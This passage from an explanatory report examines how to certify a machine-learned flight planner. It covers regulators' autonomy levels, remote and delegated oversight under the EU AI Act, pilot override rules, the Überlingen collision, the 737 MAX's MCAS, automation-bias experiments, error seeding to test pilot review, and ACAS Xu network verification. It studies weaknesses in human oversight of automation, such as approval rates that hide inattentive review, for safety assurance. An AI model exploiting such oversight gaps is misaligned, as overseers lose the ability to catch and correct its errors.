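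The summary places the largest change between 2B and 3A. At 2B the human is still predominantly responsible. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to describe a system as 2B, even if its pilot would seldom have time to object. The description would be accurate only if the pilot could override the system in practice. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

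The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies each task instead of the whole system. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot who performs the task. "Supervised" automation performs it while a pilot monitors and can take over. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but a pilot performs the task in conditions the automation can't handle. "Autonomous" automation gives the pilot no means of performing the task, so it has to behave appropriately in every possible condition. The same planner could be supervised for small turns and only assistive for diversions.

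The two regulators also disagree about vocabulary. EASA calls Level 2B "human-AI teaming". The FAA advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because automation is a tool, and describing it as a person can give pilots a wrong idea of its capabilities. For example, a pilot who thinks of the planner as a colleague may assume that it also heard a radio call about a blocked runway.

### Oversight from a distance, or by another machine

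In the Level 3 operations that EASA describes, the human end user is either remotely present or not present, which raises the question of who oversees the planner when no pilot is watching. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft adds a form of oversight for each case.

Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. For the regional jet, this might be a ground pilot responsible for several flights. The alert would have to come early enough for the ground pilot to learn the jet's position, fuel, weather and traffic before choosing an action. If that takes 60 seconds, the jet will have flown nearly 8 km. The ground pilot also can't correct a problem that the system never detects, so the component that raises the alert has to be at least partly independent of the planner. Because a radio link can fail, the jet also needs a fallback that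 works without it, as NASA's test drones had.

Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates the watching human. It resembles the checker, but its task is harder because a watching pilot may notice things that the checker's rules don't cover, such as smoke, a confused radio exchange or a series of individually acceptable proposals that make no sense together. Engineers would have to decide which of these the system must detect and show that it detects them. They would also have to rule out common-cause failures that affect both the system and the planner.

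EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems and would apply to aircraft through aviation rules. According to the online copy published by the consultancy INNOQ, the article requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee these systems effectively during use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. The article also provides that the people assigned to oversight can disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system in a safe state.

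| Article 14 | Remote oversight | Delegated oversight |
|---|---|---|
| People can oversee the system while it is in use | A person is available but looks only after an alert | A machine watches, within limits that people set beforehand |
| People can overrule its output | Yes, while the radio link works | Only if the design keeps a way for someone to send commands |
| People can stop it in a safe state | The person orders a fallback | The oversight system orders a fallback |

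Remote oversight fits the article fairly well. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it because an oversight system is not a natural person. EASA could answer that people exercise control by designing the system, setting its limits and deciding whether a flight may depart. Guillaume Soudain, who leads EASA's work on AI, told Aviation Week that full oversight of the design phase is a prerequisite at every level and that no case will fully escape human oversight.

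Delegated oversight is a looser kind of control that seems closest to what lawyers call human-in-command, in which a person controls the system as a whole and may do no more than decide whether to use it. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* separates this from a model in which a person monitors a specific automated process. The words "while in use" make it legally difficult to say whether delegated oversight is enough for an aircraft carrying passengers, and an applicant shouldn't assume that EASA's draft has settled the question.

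Because the jet has to keep flying, a stop button for the planner must both cut off the planner's commands and leave the autopilot holding a safe path.

### Rules and devices that preserve the pilot's authority

Existing rules protect the pilot's authority over conventional automation. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. They also let the pilot depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. International and European rules also give the pilot in command final authority.

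However, the FAA holds both the manufacturer and the pilot responsible. The manufacturer must design systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot must fly safely with those systems in the actual conditions. The designer must decide what role the pilot has and make sure that a qualified pilot can perform it. If the regional jet gave its crew only three seconds to assess a diversion, the crew would still be legally responsible for the flight, but the designer would have failed to give them a role they could perform.

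For large aeroplanes, several certification rules require that pilots be able to overrule the automation. Each pilot must have a control on or near the yoke or sidestick that quickly disengages the autopilot, and another near the thrust levers that does the same for the automatic thrust. The system must be designed so that a pilot who forces the controls against the autopilot does not create a hazard. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a distinct visual and audible warning, because otherwise each may think that the other pilot, or the autopilot, is flying.

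The alerting rule ranks messages by how soon the crew must respond. A warning calls for immediate awareness and action, a caution for immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory for awareness and possibly later action. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must attract attention through at least two senses. A planner's ordinary proposals would probably be advisories. A loud tone for every proposed shortcut would make it harder for the crew to pick out urgent alerts.

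The rules also require the cockpit to show the flight guidance system's current mode, any armed mode (one waiting to take effect), and any change between modes. This information matters most when the planner acts unless the crew vetoes it. The crew should be able to see, for example, that the jet will turn right in 12 seconds, why the planner proposed the turn, and how to cancel it. After the turn begins, the display should show that the planner selected the heading, so that a pilot returning from another task doesn't assume the other pilot chose it.

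Pilots should be able to reject a single proposal without disconnecting the planner, and to disconnect the planner without disconnecting the autopilot. A pilot who dislikes one turn doesn't necessarily want to fly the aircraft by hand. An override also has to last. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could interrupt an automatic nose-down function called MCAS with the trim switches on the yoke, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches, as it did repeatedly before the crashes of 2018 and 2019. If a pilot rejects a descent, the planner shouldn't propose or start the same one again moments later unless the situation has materially changed.

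### TCAS, whose advice takes priority over a controller's

Under the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a machine's instruction can take priority over a person's while the pilot stays in command. TCAS, which contains no learned planner, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. It first issues a traffic advisory to help the crew look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot is expected to begin responding within about five seconds. When both aircraft carry the system, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

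On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

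German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide standards, then clarified the rules. A pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

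The rule ranks TCAS above air traffic control so that the crew needn't compare conflicting instructions with seconds to spare, but the pilot can still refuse an advisory that would, for example, stall the aircraft. TCAS ranks first partly because it has fresher altitude information, but mainly because the other aircraft is following a matching TCAS advisory. If one pilot follows TCAS while the other follows the controller, they can be in more danger than if both had followed the same source.

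The regional jet needs a similar ranking, fixed before it enters service. A resolution advisory should suspend the planner's proposals, and the checker shouldn't change a TCAS climb into a gentler one just to suit the planned route. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory, and the pilot can take over at any time. This lets the autopilot act before the pilot intervenes, but only for one hazard and during a manoeuvre that lasts less than a minute.

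### Garmin Autoland, when the pilot cannot answer

Garmin Autoland takes over for longer and makes a choice much like the planner's. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the aircraft's systems indicate that the pilot may be incapacitated. It selects an airport based on factors such as distance, fuel, terrain, weather and runway length. It then flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. It uses conventional software. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

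Autoland acts if the pilot doesn't respond, which is reasonable because otherwise there may be nobody flying the aircraft. The airport it chooses only needs to be good enough, since almost any suitable runway is better than flying on until the fuel runs out. With a healthy crew, it would be harder to justify letting a planner divert the aircraft without an answer from them.

In the first known use of Autoland for a complete emergency landing, a Beechcraft King Air landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado on 20 December 2025. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. Autoland engaged automatically, and the two pilots, who had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, chose to leave it on because of the difficult conditions. The aircraft nevertheless broadcast automated radio messages that the pilot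 was incapacitated.

The landing is good evidence that a machine can choose an airport and complete a flight in a real emergency, but it is only one case. It also shows how hard it is to infer a pilot's condition from indirect signs. The error did little harm because the pilots could have taken control at any moment. An Autoland that locked pilots out after wrongly classifying them as incapacitated would be much more dangerous.

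### One pilot in the cockpit

A pilot's silence is harder to interpret when there is only one pilot. In a normal airliner crew, one pilot usually notices when the other stops responding. Manufacturers have studied two ways to reduce the crew. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

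A 2025 study for EASA, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as flying with two pilots. The difficulties include a pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep alone at the controls, a colleague being groggy after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks.

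These findings concern crews, not learned planners, but they affect every form of consent. If a lone pilot falls asleep, a consent system keeps the jet on its present path, perhaps past the point where it should have descended. A veto system carries out whatever the planner proposes, so a planner approved for Level 2 would in effect operate at Level 3. To support a claim of human oversight, an applicant would have to show how the aircraft would detect that the pilot was unresponsive and who or what would then take over. One concept has a pilot on the ground take over from a remote cockpit, which brings back the problems of relying on a radio link and having to learn the situation quickly.

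### Should a machine ever decide alone?

Pilot associations generally want humans to remain the decision-makers. The Air Line Pilots Association in North America, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations campaign together against removing a pilot from the airliner cockpit. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes, share the work in an emergency and deal with events that no designer foresaw. The associations also protect their members' jobs, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that. The FAA credits pilots with resilience in situations that designers and operators did not anticipate, and points out that pilots find it difficult or impossible to manage those situations when a task is autonomous.

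Other aviation professionals seem to share part of this view. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that participants in EASA's 2024 and 2025 survey accepted AI for analysis and assistance, but wanted clear rules on responsibility and a way for humans to intervene in important automated decisions. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* adds that participants worried about losing human knowledge and skills if AI took over tasks. EASA also planned to ask the public when operators should be able to intervene. Surveys can show which arrangements people would accept, but they can't determine which one prevents more accidents.

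Many developers and some regulators expect machines to receive more authority. The FAA observes that some new operations, such as a few people managing a larger group of aircraft, depend on making certain tasks autonomous. In its *Automation roadmap*, SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, expects people to concentrate on tasks and situations too complex for automation. Supporters can point out that human pilots also make fatal errors, and that requiring a person to approve every action limits how many aircraft can fly. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that certifying the machine is not enough and that rules must also define the authority under which it operates.

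The best argument for letting a machine act without the pilot's consent is that there may be no time to get it. Requiring human approval for every action would prohibit systems such as Auto GCAS and would probably lead to deaths. But this argument applies only to hazards that develop within seconds and have a well-tested escape. It gives little support to automatic diversions, because the crew usually has minutes to decide and may have information that the planner lacks.

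The learned planner need not be the component with emergency authority. In the regional jet, the checker's fallback can climb away from terrain, and TCAS can direct the crew away from traffic. Engineers can assure both by established methods. The planner could then wait for the crew's consent before a diversion, a hold or a change of altitude. If its service record were good enough, the manufacturer might apply for permission to let it make 15-degree turns without consent after a visible countdown, provided that the checker had confirmed a way back and a pilot had recently shown signs of being alert.

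## How reliably do pilots catch a bad proposal?

Requiring the planner to wait for the crew's consent protects the aircraft only if the crew rejects bad proposals. Experiments and accidents show that people often miss errors in automated advice, even when their instruments contradict it.

### From noticing a proposal to acting on it

The pilot's task has five steps. The times below are rough estimates for the regional jet, not measurements.

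| Step | What the pilot needs | 15-degree turn | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that stands out from other work | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Understand | The proposed action and the reason for it | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Compare | Weather, traffic, terrain and fuel, from sources other than the planner | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Decide | A view of what else the aircraft could do | 4 seconds | 1 minute |
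| Act | A control that accepts or rejects the proposal | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |

A failure at any step lets a bad proposal through. If a pilot completes each of the five steps correctly 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the pilot catches about 77% of bad proposals (0.95⁵).

The comparison takes the longest and is the easiest step to skip, because skipping it does no harm when the proposal is good. The comparison also requires information independent of the planner. A pilot who checks a proposed descent only against the planner's own map will miss any error in that map.

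Many airlines teach pilots to make decisions in a fixed order known as FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, a pause, decision, execution and check. A recommendation tends to reverse this order, so that the pilot starts from an answer and works back to the facts. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) call this backward reasoning in *Beyond Recommendations*.

### Mosier and Skitka's experiments

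In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called automation bias, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. Omission errors are often attributed to complacency, the habit of checking less because the automation usually works.

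In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

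Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without the aid missed 0.18, or 3%. On average, students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A planner could likewise improve the average flight while making crews worse at catching its errors, so a safety assessment has to measure the two effects separately.

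Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students tracking a symbol on a screen, who are a poor substitute for airline crews. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

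In Skitka's next experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The 48 pairs and 48 individuals followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic to do, much as a second pilot has other duties. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed airline crews and concluded in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume.

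### Do experts on real tasks do better?

Later research suggests that the student figures exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found no bias were of this kind. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though, as the false engine fire showed.

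According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, cites conflicting results on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. We therefore can't apply an error rate from medicine to a cockpit.

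The closest evidence on diversions comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 32 professional pilots in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. The pilots used one of four versions of a diversion aid. One version recommended up to three airports after an emergency. Another only highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third did both, and the fourth did neither.

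In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport an hour before landing, and the aid recommends Hanover. Hanover is close and has good ground connections, but the aid does not account for the other Hamburg flights that will also divert there. The scenario is based on a real event in which Hanover filled up. This is a realistic bad proposal because everything on the display is correct, but it omits the important fact that other flights are diverting to Hanover.

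Zhang and colleagues found that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. The groups were small, and the aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning. But a pilot would find it as hard to work out why the formula scored one airport above another as why a neural network did.

Air traffic controllers face a similar task when software proposes instructions for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two programs manage simulated traffic. One program, Hawk, follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimises plans for all aircraft together. Both displays marked the aircraft that had influenced a decision.

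This helped the controllers find errors. For example, they saw that Hawk was allowing for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, even though their speeds differed by only 12 knots. Falcon also displayed its complete plans, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". More information can therefore slow the second step of the review while helping with the third. The study reports no error rates, and neither program uses machine learning. No published experiment appears to have measured how often airline pilots catch a learned planner's bad proposals.

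### The 737 MAX and the response Boeing expected

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a design depends on a pilot response that nobody has tested realistically. A Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved MCAS, an automatic nose-down function that ran on conventional software. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what the crews did with what Boeing had assumed they would do.

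On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS responded as if the nose were too high and moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
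|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the controls | A stall warning was already shaking the captain's control column, and the crews also had airspeed and altitude disagreements to deal with |
| Pilots would act at once to relieve the force by re-trimming | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down inputs in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few |
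| Pilots would treat repeated inputs as a runaway stabiliser and follow that procedure | The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim after the second input, but the jet stayed out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling |

The Ethiopian crew's electric trim apparently came back on later. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs by the pilots. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

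Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the test pilots did not get the other alerts that the accident crews had to deal with at the same time.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A major condition is allowed to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. So if only the crew's response keeps a condition from becoming catastrophic, crews may fail no more than about once in 10,000 occasions. Two of the three crews who faced this fault crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and investigators studied them because of the crashes, but nothing in the record supports a rate of one in 10,000.

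The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. For the 737 MAX and other American airliners, it asked the FAA to have manufacturers who had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure examine the effect of every alert that might accompany it, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and add those methods to its rules and guidance. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for tools that help crews identify the most urgent action, and then to require such tools.

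A simulator test of a bad descent proposal on the regional jet should also simulate the cause of the proposal. If a false altitude reading produces it, the pilots should get the alerts, contradictory displays and radio calls that would come with that reading.

### When pilots don't follow good advice

Pilots can also err by rejecting a correct instruction or following it late. TCAS typically calls for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who starts after 12 seconds instead of the expected five therefore loses 175 feet of vertical separation.

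EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared this expectation with radar recordings in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories in about nine million flight hours. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Responses had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still incorrect.

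Pilots also complied poorly with the simplest instructions, which were to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with these advisories never exceeded 30% and that about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, although the analysts had allowed a generous margin.

These figures don't show that most pilots ignore TCAS. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots failed to comply, and some may have been able to see the other aircraft. Another estimate is that pilots did not follow only about 11% of advisories. In the simulator tests in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of each advisory's duration. The measured compliance rate therefore depends heavily on whether a late or slightly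 slow response counts as a failure. By any of these measures, however, pilots fall well short of the response that the design assumes.

False alarms may make pilots worse at judging proposals. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots followed fewer traffic alerts as the alerts became less reliable, while their performance on the main flying task improved, apparently because they had learned to give the alerts less attention. A planner that makes many pointless proposals could teach crews the same habit, and they might then reject an urgent one.

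People who are better at rejecting wrong advice are not necessarily better at accepting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets were less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but no more likely to follow correct advice.

### Which remedies work?

Explaining an AI's advice can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people without AI experience who received text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when the AI was wrong. Their agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the suggestion was correct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations also led experts to rely on AI too much,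 though explanations have reduced overreliance under some conditions.

Whether pilots catch a bad proposal probably depends partly on the type of explanation they get. "Turn right to avoid the storm" sounds convincing even if the planner has missed an aircraft on the right. If the display marks the traffic the planner used, the pilot can notice that one aircraft is unmarked, much as the controllers noticed an aircraft that Hawk should have disregarded. For the regional jet, the display should show the facts behind a proposal and list what the planner does not use, such as radio calls.

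Confidence displays have a better record if the numbers are accurate. A planner is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the proposals it marks as 90% certain are right. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw confidence displays were less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was well calibrated, but more likely to follow it when the AI was overconfident. Calibration is hard to establish for proposals that nobody can easily score, especially in rare situations, where pilots need it most.

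Offering several options instead of one can help only if the pilot looks past the first. Some of the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study considered only the top option in the table. Others edited the aid's criteria until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the recommendation as confirmation, although it was no longer an independent check on the pilot or the aid. The continuous hints seem more promising because they help pilots prepare their own plan before any recommendation appears.

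Designers can also delay a recommendation or ask for the pilot's choice first. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods reduce excessive reliance, but users dislike them. They also take time. Asking the crew to name an airport before showing the planner's choice is reasonable in cruise, but the method is unsuitable when traffic is 15 seconds away.

Training can help people reject wrong instructions. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training. Students told they had to verify every instruction followed 3.31, and displaying the word "Verify" made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so training alone is not enough.

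The students only heard about such errors. Practice on wrong proposals in a simulator might work better, because pilots would also learn what the planner's errors look like. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme was effective for TCAS, whereas changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. A sense of responsibility may also help. Mosier and colleagues found that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports no significant effect when experimenters tried to impose accountability on pilots.

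Airbus presents its autopilot function for TCAS advisories as a remedy for poor compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

### Telling a good planner from a weak review

Suppose crews approve 99.8% of a planner's proposals. We can't tell from that rate whether the planner is very good or the crews have stopped checking. In this invented example, 10 of 10,000 proposals are bad.

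| | Attentive crews | Inattentive crews |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals rejected | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Good proposals rejected | 20 of 9,990 | 20 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 99.71% | 99.80% |

The attentive crews approved one bad proposal and the inattentive crews ten, but their overall approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In normal operations, airlines don't know which proposals were bad, so they could not tell which crews were attentive.

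Testers can solve this problem by seeding errors, which means inserting proposals they know to be wrong among normal ones and counting how many the pilots reject, as Skitka did with the faulty aid. For the regional jet, they should do this in a simulator. They also have to count the good proposals that pilots reject, because a pilot who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch about half of the bad ones.

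The rule for test hours without a failure also applies to seeded errors. If pilots catch all 30 seeded errors in a test, the result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than about one in 10. If they catch all 300 in a larger test, the limit falls to about one in 100. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real flying.

A pilot who has found one error in a test session will look for more. In service, errors would be much rarer. If the planner makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will meet one about every 12 years. The most informative result is therefore how each pilot responds to the first error testers insert after a long run of good proposals. Clegg, Vieane and Sebok used this approach to compare wrong advice with missing advice. If testers count only first errors, they would need 300 pilots to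 support a claim that pilots miss fewer than one in 100.

Some seeded errors should have few obvious signs. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 airline pilots with a gradual engine failure and a build-up of ice. Testers should also choose errors that the checker would accept, since these are the ones the pilot has to catch. If the checker blocks 99 of 100 bad proposals, the remaining one may look safe because of a false altitude or an outdated map. A pilot with the same information will probably catch a smaller share of these than of bad proposals in general.

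### How much credit can a safety assessment give?

A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating how likely human error is with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but were still not a normal part of certification. The FAA still considers such an estimate infeasible. An applicant therefore has little basis for multiplying the planner's error rate by the rate at which pilots miss those errors and presenting the result as proof.

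If a proposal leaves less time than the review takes, the assessment should give human review no credit. For slower decisions, such as a diversion in cruise, an applicant could cite human review to argue for a milder class of failure condition. If 30 pilots each caught the first error they faced, that would support reducing the estimated failure probability by about a factor of ten, but only for errors like those in the test. This reduction is useful but small compared with a target of one in a billion.

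The pilot's review is more valuable for problems that the checker was not built to find, such as a blocked runway or an airport that is about to fill up. The applicant should keep the review for these cases and show that the checker and fallback meet the target for catastrophic failures even if the pilot approves every proposal.

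## What can be verified about the learned planner itself?

A checker or pilot who misses some unsafe proposals protects the aircraft well only if the planner rarely makes them, so an applicant also needs evidence about the planner. Developers who call a network "verified" may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets a stated property for every input in a region | A mathematical proof | The property may not capture what safety requires |
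| The aircraft stays safe over time with the network choosing its actions | An analysis of the network and the aircraft's motion together, or simulation | The model of the aircraft, its sensors or other traffic |
| Performance in testing carries over to service | Flight data, and a comparison of test conditions with service conditions | Service may bring conditions that the tests left out |

Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs about a planner's behavior, shows that the nine-action planner never proposes a descent within 1,000 feet of the minimum altitude. The jet could still fly level into a ridge. A faulty sensor could also report that the jet is 1,500 feet above the minimum when it is only 500 feet above, in which case the proof would not rule out a descent.

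### ACAS Xu, a table squeezed into 45 networks

Most research on these proofs has used one aviation example, ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter and calculates the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation, with a collision penalized far more heavily than an unnecessary turn. The results are stored in a very large table for use in flight.

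Werner points out that such tables are hard to store on the certified computers that aircraft carry today. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS Xu table in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the resulting system, which receives seven values: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each of the 45 combinations of time (nine values) and previous advisory (five values) has its own network, which takes the other five values as inputs.

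Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, so all 45 networks together have about 600,000. Each network is therefore comparable in size to a small version of the nine-action planner.

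The compression loses some information, so the networks sometimes disagree with the table. Werner describes a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory and still returns the correct values. Essentially, the aircraft also stores the correct answers for the entries that the networks get wrong. This works because the table defines the right answer for every entry. A planner that chooses diversions has no such table, so its developers have to write down properties it must satisfy and check those instead.

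### How a verifier proves a property

Researchers wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier checks this property by searching the whole region of such inputs for one where the network does not advise a turn. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property for infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

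The search is difficult because each unit replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The rest of the network is linear, and standard algorithms handle it easily. But each unit can be either zero or positive, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this exponential growth limited earlier verifiers.

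*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a unit's output temporarily mismatch its input and corrects the mismatch as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only when these corrections are not enough. This approach let the solver handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could, including the ACAS Xu networks.

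The fastest tools now calculate bounds on each unit's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might take one input x between 0 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x), with the requirement that the total stay below 0.6. Each unit can reach 0.5 by itself, so a simple bound on the total is 1, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the range at x = 0.5. In each half, one of the units is always zero, so the total is at most 0.5 and the property holds.

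Verification tools have improved quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu problems, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, most of them in a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

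Most of the counterexamples concern one rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A counterexample can also mean that the rule is too broad. For example, the rule that requires a turn towards safety when an intruder is dead ahead fails on three networks, but these handle encounters with at least 60 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, when waiting may be reasonable. Someone who understands the operation therefore has to review each counterexample before anyone retrains the network.

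For the regional jet, a proof that the planner never proposes a low descent would add little, because the mask already removes that action with a simple comparison. A verifier is more useful for properties that are hard to enforce in flight. For example, it could show that, in a given region, an altitude error of 50 feet never changes the planner's proposal from a climb to a descent.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

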